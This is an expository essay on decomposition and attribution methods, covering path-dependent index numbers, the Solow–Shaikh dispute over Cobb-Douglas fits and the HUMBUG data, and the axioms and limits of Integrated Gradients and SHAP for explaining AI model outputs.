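Changing one factor completely before touching the next is artificial, because prices, technology and spending really change together, a little at a time. Over a very short interval, the interaction between two changes is negligible because it is a product of two tiny numbers. The change in y then divides in only one way, with each factor contributing its own small change multiplied by its current effect on y. Adding up these contributions gives a line integral. For the shop, the price's contribution is the integral of quantity with respect to price, ∫q dp. The Divisia index applies the same idea to growth rates, weighting the growth of each item by its current share of the total value.

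The path determines the integral, and different paths give different integrals. If the shop's price changes before its sales do, the integral is 500, and if sales change first, it is 400. If both move in straight lines at constant speed, it is 450, which is also the Shapley value. If both change at constant percentage rates, it is 445, the result of the logarithmic method. The straight-line path gives the Shapley value for any product of factors, so an analyst who averages all 24 orders of the Dutch factors gets the same numbers as one who assumes that the four factors moved in straight lines from 1986 to 1992. Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, points out that every index that compares two periods corresponds to a line integral along some curve, so choosing a formula amounts to choosing a path.

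Price and sales can have nonzero contributions even when both end where they started, because the contributions depend on the path. Suppose that the shop raises its price from 10 to 15 while selling 100 units, sales then fall to 80, the price returns to 10, and sales recover to 100. The price contributes +500 when it rises and −400 when it falls, for a total of +100, while sales contribute a total of −100. After ten such cycles the totals would be +1,000 and −1,000, although revenue would be unchanged.

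Hulten (1973), in *Divisia index numbers*, worked out when a Divisia index avoids this problem. The prices used as weights must equal the slopes of an underlying function, such as a production function that relates a country's output to its labour and capital. The function must also keep the same shape at every scale (homotheticity). Prices then depend on quantities in a fixed way, and the index returns to its starting value whenever the quantities do. A later survey, *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001), describes these conditions as hard to meet. A production function for a whole economy exists only if the functions of its individual producers are identical up to a constant multiplier. Without one, an index that starts at 100 may not return to 100 when quantities return to their starting values, and repeated cycles could take it to any value.

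The parts of an index may depend on the path taken even when the total, like the shop's gain in revenue, does not. Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, describes path-dependent estimates as "local" to the path an economy actually followed. Where no correction is available, he writes, analysts must use more complex statistical methods or "simply live with the suspicion of non-uniqueness".

The Dutch tables cover only 1986 and 1992, so they fit any path between those years. Data for the years in between would narrow the range of possible paths. If the shop's price and sales moved steadily and its owner had accounts for ten equal steps, the results from the two orders would differ by 10 instead of 100. In *Using additional information in structural decomposition analysis*, Fernández-Vázquez, Los and Ramos-Carvajal (2008) used further information about the path to study Spanish labour costs.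 But even a known path would not show whether the price rise caused the fall in sales.

### What an average is an answer to

The case for averaging is that it removes an arbitrary choice. Audoly and colleagues add that treating the factors symmetrically makes the result easier to interpret. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, present the Shapley value as a sound, non-arbitrary way to divide interaction effects when a business measure changes.

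Dietzenbacher and Los accept part of this argument. Their remark about concealment concerns midpoint weights, and they recommend the mean of all the orders. But they want researchers to publish the range or standard deviation with it. They also think that the convenient average available for two factors has distracted economists from how serious the problem becomes with more factors. Their results for the whole economy show why the range matters. Total labour costs rose by 79,233 million guilders, and the level of demand accounts for between 60% and 69% of this in every order. The ranking of technology and the mix, however, reverses between some of the orders. Technology has a slightly higher mean, at 4,557 million against 4,391 million for the mix, but its contribution ranges from 3,907 to 5,258 million and that of the mix from 3,505 to 5,421 million.

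The average over all orders, known as the Shapley value, is the right answer to some questions. Two departments can use it to divide a joint saving if they agree that neither should benefit from being counted first. If the factors really changed one at a time, with every order equally likely, the average is each factor's expected contribution. If they all changed together at constant rates, it is the contribution each factor built up along the actual path.

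Someone planning a policy usually wants to know how much lower labour costs in bars would have been in 1992 if the mix of demand had stayed as it was in 1986, or how much costs would have risen if only the mix had changed. The orders in which the mix changes last give the first figure, which is at or near the top of the range, around 120 million guilders. The orders in which the mix changes first give the second, around 83 million. The mean of 101.3 million is neither, because it combines both figures with six others, in which one or two of the remaining factors have changed. Each figure also relies on the identification assumption that a different mix would have left the other three factors unchanged.

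Averaging over orders also leaves open what counts as a factor. Suppose three factors each double from 1 to 2, so their product rises from 1 to 8. The Shapley value gives each factor a third of the increase of 7, or about 2.33. If the analyst combines two of them into one factor that rises from 1 to 4, the remaining factor's share becomes 2.5, although it still doubles from 1 to 2.

An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. An online service has two data centres. Its success rate fell by 4.76 percentage points, from 50 out of 70 requests to 100 out of 150, even though the rate improved at both centres. The less reliable centre had taken on five times as many requests. If the factors are the centres' success rates and their shares of the traffic, the Shapley value attributes +7.62 points to better rates and −12.38 to the shift in traffic. If the factors are the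 total numbers of successes and requests, it attributes +52.38 points to successes and −57.14 to requests. Both divisions are exact and satisfy Shapley's conditions, but the second relies on an impossible state with 100 successes out of 70 requests. Reporting the range over orders would not correct this, because every order uses the same factors.

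## Growth accounting and the HUMBUG data: a good fit that tests nothing

Dutch labour costs are an exact product of four factors, so economists can divide up their growth with nothing left over. The growth of a whole economy is harder to divide because nobody knows the formula that turns labour and capital into output. Growth accounting subtracts the growth that labour and capital account for and leaves the rest as a residual. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow interpreted this residual as technical change, in a paper that became the model for later work on productivity. His equation fitted American data almost perfectly, and economists have argued ever since about whether the fit is evidence of anything.

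### Solow's residual

Solow started from an aggregate production function, an equation that gives an economy's whole output Q from its total capital K and labour L. He wrote it as Q = A·f(K, L), where the multiplier A rises as technology improves. Let q stand for output per hour of work, k for capital per hour, s for the share of profits in income, and g(x) for the growth rate of x. Solow calculated the growth of A as

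g(A) = g(q) − s·g(k).

If output per hour grows by 2.5%, capital per hour grows by 3%, and profits are a third of income, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and the residual is 1.5 points.

Anyone with the national accounts can do this subtraction, but interpreting the result as technical change requires several identification assumptions. The production function must exist and have constant returns to scale, so that doubling the inputs doubles output. Technical change must be neutral, raising output in the same proportion whatever the mix of capital and labour. Each factor must also earn its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it, because otherwise capital's share of income would not equal its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when capital grows by 1%. If profits include monopoly gains, for example, s overstates what capital adds,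 and the residual is too small whenever capital per hour is growing. Solow wrote that talking seriously of an aggregate production function takes more than the usual suspension of disbelief.

Between 1909 and 1949 American output per hour doubled. Solow attributed 87.5% of the increase to technical change and only 12.5% to capital. He then chained the yearly residuals together, starting from A = 1 in 1909, and divided each year's q by A to remove technical change and reveal the underlying function. The values of q/A lay almost exactly on a Cobb-Douglas curve, a form that Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas had introduced to the subject in 1928:

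Q = A·c·K^β·L^(1−β).

Here c is a constant and β is the elasticity of capital. Solow estimated β at 0.353, and the curve accounted for 99.92% of the variation (R² = 0.9992).

### A Cobb-Douglas function from the accounts alone

The economist Anwar Shaikh published an objection in 1974. Shaikh, in *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, an expanded version from 1980, derived the same function from an additive identity. National income is the sum of wages and profits. If w is the average wage and r is the rate of profit (total profits divided by the capital stock), then

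Q = wL + rK.

This equation holds in every economy, because r is by definition the number that makes it hold. Dividing by L gives q = w + rk. When all of these change over time, the change in q is the change in w, plus k times the change in r, plus r times the change in k. The wage share w/q is 1 − s and the profit share rk/q is s, so dividing through by q gives

g(q) = (1 − s)·g(w) + s·g(r) + s·g(k).

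Solow's equation has the same left side and last term, so his residual must equal (1 − s)·g(w) + s·g(r), a weighted average of the growth rates of wages and the rate of profit. In the example above, if shares were constant, wages would grow by 2.5% and the rate of profit would fall by 0.5%. The weighted average would be two thirds of 2.5% minus one third of 0.5%, which is again 1.5%.

Now suppose that s stays at a constant value β. Adding up the growth rates over time (integrating them) gives

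ln q = ln B + β ln k + ln c,

where B is the accumulated level of the residual and c is a constant. Undoing the logarithms and multiplying by L gives

Q = B·c·K^β·L^(1−β).

This is a Cobb-Douglas function with constant returns and neutral technical change. Capital also appears to earn its marginal product, because the slope of Q in K is βQ/K, which equals r. But the derivation assumed nothing about production. In later simulations, Shaikh generated data from a model in which capital and labour cannot replace each other, and a Cobb-Douglas function fitted those data well too.

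The derivation closely approximates Solow's coefficients without a regression. The profit share averaged 0.35 in the years Solow used, and the first year's figures then fix the constant at −0.725. Solow's regression gave 0.353 and −0.729.

The economist W. P. Hogan had made a similar point in 1958, noting that a constant profit share guarantees an exact fit. Solow conceded that the method was tautological but replied that "not all tautology is bad". The American profit share was not exactly constant, ranging from 0.312 to 0.397, and larger swings could have made the fit worse, so a close fit does show that the shares were stable.

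### Spelling HUMBUG

To show how little the production data matter, Shaikh invented an economy whose data points spell HUMBUG on a graph of output per worker and capital per worker. He gave it the profit shares from Solow's American data and applied Solow's procedure.

| Year | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Shift factor B | Output ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
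| 1910 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| 1911 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 1912 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| 1913 | 2.10 | 0.70 | 0.860 | 0.814 |
| 1914 | 2.20 | 0.70 | 0.846 | 0.826 |
| 1915 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.725 | 0.828 |
| 1916 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 0.965 | 0.830 |

In the first four years, which draw the left stroke of the H, capital does not change. The procedure puts every movement of output into B, and dividing by B cancels it again, so the whole stroke collapses to a single point at 0.800. On the crossbar, capital grows by 5% in 1913 while output stays the same. The profit share is 0.33, so the procedure credits capital with 5 × 0.33 = 1.65% growth and lowers B by the same percentage. Adjusted output then rises by about 1.65%, whether or not the extra capital produced anything. The slope of the "production function" is the profit share that the analyst put in. (The small differences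 among the last three values are rounding.)

The curve fitted to all the years was ln(q/B) = −0.453 + 0.34 ln k, with an R² of 0.993. Shaikh had calculated an intercept of −0.459 and a slope of 0.34 from the average profit share and the first year's figures.

### Solow's page in reply

Solow (1974) replied to Shaikh's note in a one-page comment, *Law of Production and Laws of Algebra*, which the journal printed beside it. He called the note a misconception and denied that the 1957 exercise had ever tested aggregate production functions or the theory that factors earn their marginal products. The exercise was a way of estimating technical change. With stable factor shares, it was bound to produce a Cobb-Douglas function, and everything else went into the shift factor.

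Solow then explained what economists mean when they say that production functions "work". The function must fit data on inputs and output without using the factor shares, and its slopes must still come close to those shares. Data can fail this test, and the HUMBUG data did when Solow regressed output per worker directly on capital per worker and a steady time trend. The coefficient on capital was −0.33 with a standard error of 0.76, and the R² was 0.005.

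He did not report the same regression for his own American data. Felipe and McCombie (2025), in *The Aggregate Production Function*, ran it.

| Data | Solow's 1957 procedure: capital coefficient | R² | Direct fit with a steady trend: capital coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.353 | 0.999 | −0.081 | 0.971 |
| HUMBUG | 0.34 | 0.993 | −0.33 | 0.005 |

The direct fit to the American data has a high R² because output per hour rose steadily, by about 1.9% a year, and the trend captures this. The coefficient on capital should be about 0.34 but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Solow was right that a direct fit can fail, but the American data also fail by his standard.

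A defender of the production function can attribute a poor fit to the assumed linear trend, since technology need not improve at a constant rate. Shaikh made the same defence of the HUMBUG data. He argued that nothing in the theory requires a linear trend, and replaced it with a flexible function of time that gave an R² of 0.82, or 0.68 after correction for the number of parameters. That function has 16 parameters for 38 data points, so the close fit is unremarkable. It does show that if technology may follow any path, almost any data with stable shares will fit the production function.

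Shaikh also disputed Solow's account of what he had intended. Solow's 1957 paper announced a plan to reconstruct the aggregate production function, called the fit "remarkably tight" and used regressions to confirm a visual impression of diminishing returns. None of this would have been necessary if the function's shape had been known beforehand. But the paper did acknowledge that the match between the coefficient and the profit share could not confirm the theory of marginal products, because the share was used in the calculation.

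### Why the function fits so often

Cobb and Douglas estimated elasticities of 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital without using factor shares in their regression. These estimates were close to the shares of wages and profits, and many later studies found similar matches. Solow once told the economist Franklin Fisher that nobody would still be discussing aggregate production functions if Douglas had found the two numbers reversed.

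Fisher tested why the function matches the data in a simulation published in 1971. He gave each industry its own Cobb-Douglas function and its own type of machine. This broke the rule that producers' functions must be identical up to a multiplier, so no aggregate function existed. An aggregate Cobb-Douglas function still fitted well and predicted wages accurately whenever the wage share happened to be roughly constant. Fisher concluded that stable shares explain the success of the Cobb-Douglas function and not the reverse. Shaikh later showed that the income identity predicts two results Fisher had reported about which version of the function fits best. When only technology improves, the residual grows at a constant rate, so the best version has a steady trend. When only the stock of machines grows, the residual is close to zero, so the best version has no trend.

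In 1963, Herbert Simon and Ferdinand Levy made the corresponding argument for comparisons between firms. If all firms pay the same wage and earn the same rate of profit, their data lie on the plane Q = wL + rK. A Cobb-Douglas surface fitted to these data will deviate slightly from the plane, but its coefficients will match the factor shares. Simon later calculated that the error would stay below 15% even if capital per worker varied 25-fold between firms, and would average less than 5% over realistic ranges. *On the Cobb-Douglas and all that …* (Carter, 2011) includes letters from 1971 in which Simon pressed such criticisms and Solow defended the function. Simon also raised the matter in his Nobel lecture.

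Felipe and McCombie describe a simulation in which the factor shares differ from the true output elasticities. They created ten firms with a known physical production function, in which labour had an elasticity of 0.25 and capital 0.75, the reverse of the usual estimates. Each firm set its price one third above its labour cost per unit, which makes the wage share 1 ÷ (4/3) = 0.75. They then estimated the function from money values, as economists must when they add up different goods such as bread, aircraft and haircuts, and obtained 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, with an R² of 0.999. When they replaced the physical quantities with random numbers, so that no production function existed, the regression on money values gave the same coefficients.

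The result is unusually clean because all ten firms paid the same wage and earned the same rate of profit. Felipe and McCombie later found, in work with Aashish Mehta, that estimates from money values can differ from both the factor shares and the true elasticities. The estimates come close to the shares when wages and profit rates vary little between firms.

Solow objected in 1987 that Shaikh's argument would apply word for word to a single factory with well-defined physical inputs, where a regression surely could reveal something about the technology. Felipe and McCombie agree that a regression could do so, but deny that Shaikh's argument applies to such a factory. A regression on tonnes, machines and hours contains no prices, so the income identity does not determine its coefficients. Economists seldom have such physical data for a firm and never for a whole economy.

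### Part time or full time

The dispute resumed after Jonathan Temple defended aggregate production functions in a 2006 article. Felipe and McCombie (2009), in *On the Motion of the Planets and Temple's "Aggregate Production Functions and Growth Economics"*, replied that Temple had underestimated the criticisms, especially the one based on the identity. Temple (2010), in *Aggregate production functions, growth economics, and the part-time tyranny of the identity*, agreed that the problem is real and should be better known, but argued that Felipe and McCombie sometimes exaggerate its scope.

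Temple's main argument is that the identity produces a Cobb-Douglas function only under further assumptions, such as constant factor shares and steady growth in wages and profit rates. Where these assumptions fail, the function fits badly, as in comparisons between rich and poor countries, whose wages differ enormously. Temple thinks a researcher who finds a poor fit there is right to conclude that the Cobb-Douglas form is wrong. He adds that if a stable production relationship did generate the data, and the researcher specifies it correctly and controls for productivity, the estimates need not be biased.

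Felipe and McCombie (2013), in *Aggregate Production Functions and the Accounting Identity Critique*, answered that the critique applies "full time", even when factor shares vary. In that case, a more flexible function will follow the identity more closely than the Cobb-Douglas does, and economists will report that function as the technology. One piece of evidence comes from Australian manufacturing. Using a flexible form called the translog, John Whiteman estimated that the efficiency of labour grew by 3.78% a year and that of capital by 0.78%. McCombie and Robert Dixon compared these figures with factor incomes and found that real wages had grown by 3.76% a year and the rate of profit by 0.78%.

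Felipe and McCombie also accuse Temple of circular reasoning, because his last argument begins by supposing that the production relationship exists. This is a little unfair, since a conditional statement can be true even if its condition is false. But a researcher who has only money values cannot tell from the fit whether the condition holds. Temple is right that a particular function can fail to fit, and a researcher can learn from the failure about how shares, wages and profits behave. But the failure does not help to decide whether an aggregate production function exists, because both sides can blame a poor fit on the wrong choice of formula.

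### What the fit can and cannot support

The point can be put in terms of probability. Observing a result multiplies the odds in favour of a hypothesis by

P(result if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(result if it is false).

When factor shares are stable, Solow's procedure gives a close fit whether or not an aggregate production function exists. The probability of a close fit is near 1 in both cases, so finding one barely changes the odds that the function exists. The stability of the shares also needs explaining. Either a Cobb-Douglas economy with competitive markets or firms that set prices by a constant mark-up would explain it.

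Running a method on nonsense data is a practical way to find out whether its result would appear anyway, and interpretability researchers use untrained networks for a similar purpose. Sabatino (2026), in *Humbug Labor Values*, applied this check to Shaikh's own work. Shaikh had tested the labour theory of value, which holds that the prices of goods are proportional to the labour needed to make them. He calculated the labour contained in each American industry's output and found that it closely matched the industry's sales. Sabatino points out that the calculation uses sales and wages in money, so the test compares sales with a function of sales.

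After reproducing Shaikh's result, she shuffled sales, value added and pay among the industries and filled in the purchases between them at random, subject to the national accounting identities. In the scrambled economy, film and sound-recording companies spent most of their money on waste management. Labour and sales still matched closely, even when the table of purchases spelled HUMBUG. The match is therefore not evidence for the labour theory of value, though the theory could still be true.

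The accounting identity does not determine the size of Solow's residual. Felipe and McCombie attribute his finding about technical change to the identity alone. They argue that capital tends to grow about as fast as output, so the residual must be roughly labour's share multiplied by the growth in output per hour. But how fast capital grows is an empirical fact that does not follow from the identity. With a profit share of 0.35, the residual would be 65% of the growth in output per hour if capital and output grew equally fast. Solow's figure was 87.5% because capital grew more slowly than output. His residual is therefore an empirical measure of the average growth of wages and profit rates, and it would measure technical change if independent evidence supported his assumptions about production.

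An economist quoted in Equitable Growth (2014) takes a similar view. The economist doubts that aggregate functions measure "arbitrary things" but warns against using them for counterfactuals without knowing which assumptions they contain. Solow named two such assumptions in his Nobel lecture, that market prices roughly match marginal products and that aggregation does not hopelessly distort the relationship.

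Researchers can test such assumptions without fitting an aggregate function. According to Felipe and McCombie's *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"* (2024), Daniel Wilson used firm-level data in 2009 to test whether different kinds of capital can be added into a single stock, which requires them to be perfect substitutes. He found that high-tech equipment tends to complement low-tech equipment, and that software saves labour while trucks and general-purpose machinery increase the need for it. His results strongly rejected the conditions for a single measure of capital, even within one firm.

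## Integrated Gradients and SHAP: complete attributions that need not predict behaviour

Researchers can run an AI model on any input, so they can compare a set of exact attributions with what the model actually does. Economists cannot check a decomposition of growth this way, because they cannot rerun the economy with different inputs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are attribution methods that divide a single output among the features of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application. Both satisfy completeness. Completeness does not imply that raising a feature with a positive attribution would raise the output, or that a feature with an attribution of zero has no effect, though users often interpret attributions this way.

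### How Integrated Gradients adds up

A model's gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected to using it as a measure of importance because it overlooks inputs whose effect has levelled off. In their example, a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is higher than at an input of 0.

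Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Feature i receives

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt,

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attribution is the distance the feature has moved, multiplied by the average slope of the output in that feature along the way. With a baseline of 0, the input in the example receives 1. The gradient and the attribution are both correct, but they describe different changes. A small change to an input of 2 does nothing to the output, while a change all the way to 0 lowers it by 1.

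Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write g(t) for the output at the point x′ + t(x − x′), so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)).

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), and each term on the right becomes one attribution, so

f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ.

The same argument works for any smooth path, as it does for the line integrals behind the Divisia index. It requires only that the model be smooth, so the attributions of an untrained network add up as exactly as those of a trained one.

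Integrated Gradients can be undefined when a function is not smooth. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives the example of max(x₁, x₂), which has a crease where its two inputs are equal. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along this crease, where the slopes the method needs do not exist. For most networks, a computer can approximate the integral by a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate it to within 5%. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to approximately the change in output, and to add steps if they do not.

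Attributions can also prompt useful investigation. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions even though they had different neighbours. They then examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

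### How SHAP adds up

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It applies the Shapley value, the same average over all orders that economists use for labour costs, to a model's features. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in a set S are present. SHAP starts with no features, adds them one at a time, credits each with the change in output, and averages each feature's credits over all orders. As in the Dutch decompositions, each step starts where the last one ended, so the credits in any order sum to the output with every feature present minus the output with none, and so do the averages. Since v is the model's actual output f(x) when all features are present, and usually the average output over a reference dataset when none are, the attributions sum to f(x) − E[f(X)].

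Integrated Gradients and SHAP are closely related. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) divides each feature's change from baseline to input into many small steps and applies the Shapley value to the steps. As the steps shrink, the path traced by taking them in random order approaches the straight line from baseline to input, and the resulting attributions approach those of Integrated Gradients.

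The two methods agree for a simple product but can differ for other functions. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

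### One product, several divisions

The attributions for x₁x₂ at (1, 1) depend on the path as well as the baseline. On the straight line from (0, 0), both inputs equal t as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope of the output in x₁ is x₂, which equals t, so x₁ receives the integral of t from 0 to 1, which is one half. By symmetry, x₂ also receives one half. If x₁ changes first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ receives all of the attribution.

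| Baseline | Path | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | x₁ changes first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ changes first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | Straight line | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, x₁ receives zero because it has the same value in the baseline and the input, which makes the factor (x₁ − x′₁) in the formula zero whatever the slope. Yet lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.9 at the input (1, 1) lowers the output to 0.9. Similarly, in image models with a black baseline, black pixels always receive zero, even if the model relies on their being black.

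Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. For text, they set the vectors that represent the words to zero, which corresponds to no actual text but worked well in their tests. In tabular data, zero can have an arbitrary meaning. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zero baseline can produce counterintuitive results for features such as height and weight. With a baseline of average values, a person of average height and weight gets zero attribution for both features. The baseline determines what the input is compared with, as the reference group does in a wage decomposition.

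### What it means for a feature to be absent

A model needs a value for every feature, so SHAP must fill in values for the absent ones. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* proposed the conditional expectation, which averages the output over cases that share the present features' values. Because this is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee approximated it with the marginal expectation, which draws the absent features from the data regardless of the present features' values. The approximation is exact only if the features are independent.

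Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal expectations SHAP uses to approximate conditional expectations are themselves the right quantity. Suppose that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model ignores x₂, but in the data x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. With marginal expectations, x₁ receives 0.5 and x₂ receives nothing. With conditional expectations, each receives 0.25, because learning that x₂ equals 1 reveals that x₁ equals 1 too.

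Janzing and colleagues treat a program's inputs as causes of its output, whatever the causal relations between income, age and education in the world. They conclude that an attribution should measure what happens when someone changes an input and leaves the others alone. But the marginal version evaluates the model on combinations such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. A network's output on such combinations may be an artefact, as Sundararajan and colleagues suspected of mixtures of an image with its baseline.

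Using conditional expectations can also produce nonzero attributions for features the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements on 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but the conditional attributions for the other seven were also nonzero. An auditor relying on such attributions could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature. Conditional attributions also stop distinguishing between features when values seldom repeat. If no other case shares any of a patient's exact values, fixing any one feature singles out that patient. The first feature in every order then receives the whole difference, and averaging over the orders gives all features equal attributions. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data produced this result.

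Even the sum of the attributions can depend on how the analyst samples the inputs. Suppose the model computes x₁x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is then 0.5, so the attributions at (1, 1), where the output is 1, sum to 0.5. If the analyst draws the two inputs independently instead, the average output is 0.25 and the attributions sum to 0.75.

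*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third way to fill in absent features, using knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world. If education raises income, an attribution to education can include the part of its effect that runs through income. The method can separate this indirect effect from the direct effect, but the analyst must supply the causal relations as an identification assumption.

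### What the uniqueness theorems assume

Many advocates of these methods cite theorems showing that only one method has a given list of desirable properties. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to such properties, called axioms, because they could not determine by experiment whether a strange attribution came from a fault in the method or in the model. Hancox-Li and Kumar object that researchers call properties desirable without saying for what purpose. They note that game theorists themselves described some of Shapley's conditions as "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent".

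The theorem for SHAP requires an exact sum, zero attribution for absent features, and consistency. Consistency means that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Sundararajan and Najmi found that these properties do not single out the Shapley value. For the product x₁x₂x₃, with all inputs equal to 1, adding the features in a fixed order attributes the whole output to the last one. This method satisfies all three properties but treats identical inputs differently. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that adding a symmetry requirement makes the Shapley value unique. The theorem takes v(S) as given, so it does not determine whether to use conditional or marginal expectations.

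The theorems for Integrated Gradients come from the economics of cost sharing. Suppose several towns build a waterworks whose cost depends on how much water each town demands, and they need a rule for dividing the bill. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley described a rule that raises all demands from zero in proportion and charges each town for its share of the growing cost. Integrated Gradients is this rule with features in place of towns and the model's output in place of the cost. Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) gives a direct proof that every rule in a broad class of cost-sharing rules is a sum of path methods, each of which follows one route from zero to the actual demands.

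Sundararajan and colleagues used this result to argue that only path methods satisfy completeness and three other axioms. But Friedman's theorem also allows weighted averages of path methods, such as the Shapley value, which averages over n! stepwise paths. In addition, the theory of cost sharing assumes that costs never fall when demand rises, but a model's output can rise and fall many times between the baseline and the input.

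*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, by Daniel Lundstrom and Meisam Razaviyayn, repairs the argument by also requiring that no attribution be negative if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. Singling out the straight-line path takes further assumptions. One version of the theorem assumes a single path, equal treatment of interchangeable features, and attributions that do not depend on units such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. Another assumes proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input's attribution is proportional to that input's size.

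Proportionality is reasonable for investors who put money into the same fund but, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit, less clearly so for pixels or medical measurements. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at the point (5, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best for every purpose.

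### An impossibility theorem

None of these axioms requires an attribution to predict what happens when an input changes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether complete attributions can still support such predictions. They focused on how the output changes when one feature moves a short distance δ up or down from its actual value. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would improve their chance of approval, or a hospital may want to know whether a model that reads X-rays is sensitive to a watermark on the image.

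The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness has its usual meaning, with the baseline value averaged over a distribution of baselines, which may be a single point. Linearity concerns models without interactions. If f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), a linear method gives feature j the same attribution as it would give for the function fⱼ alone. For such a model, the two properties together determine every attribution:

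φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

Integrated Gradients is complete and linear wherever it is well defined, and so is SHAP with marginal expectations. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for SHAP with conditional expectations but have not proved it.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as feature j increases. The user sees only the attributions and applies some rule to them, which may be random. Specificity is the probability that the rule reports "rises" when the output rises, and sensitivity is the probability that it reports "falls" when the output falls. Each is the lowest value over all the models in question, so a rule scores well only if it works for every model.

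The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline distribution must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, as a black image or a training set normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave as the user specifies near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, every rule satisfies

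specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No rule based on the attributions can guarantee better than this limit, and a rule that doesn't use the attributions can already reach it. For example, reporting "falls" 30% of the time regardless of the attributions gives a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

The proof constructs two models that differ in the behaviour the user asks about but receive the same attributions. In a small example, the models have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and their outputs are linear between the points in the table.

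| Value of the feature | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 (actual value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Near the actual value, A's output rises and B's output falls. A complete method must give the feature an attribution of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for both models. If a rule reports "falls" with probability p when the attribution is 0.5, it does so for both models. Its specificity is at most 1 − p because of A, and its sensitivity is at most p because of B.

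The general proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the slopes of its linear pieces farther from the input. This raises or lowers the average output over the baseline distribution, so it can give the feature any attribution. Two models can therefore share an attribution and behave in opposite ways, or behave identically near the input and have different attributions. This is partly because the attributions must sum exactly, which makes them depend on the output at a distant baseline that is irrelevant to the user's question.

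Bilodeau and colleagues show why this matters by citing a study in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to assess the eligibility rules for cancer trials. Liu and colleagues took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone could not establish this conclusion, but it does not show that the conclusion was false.

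### From possible models to trained networks

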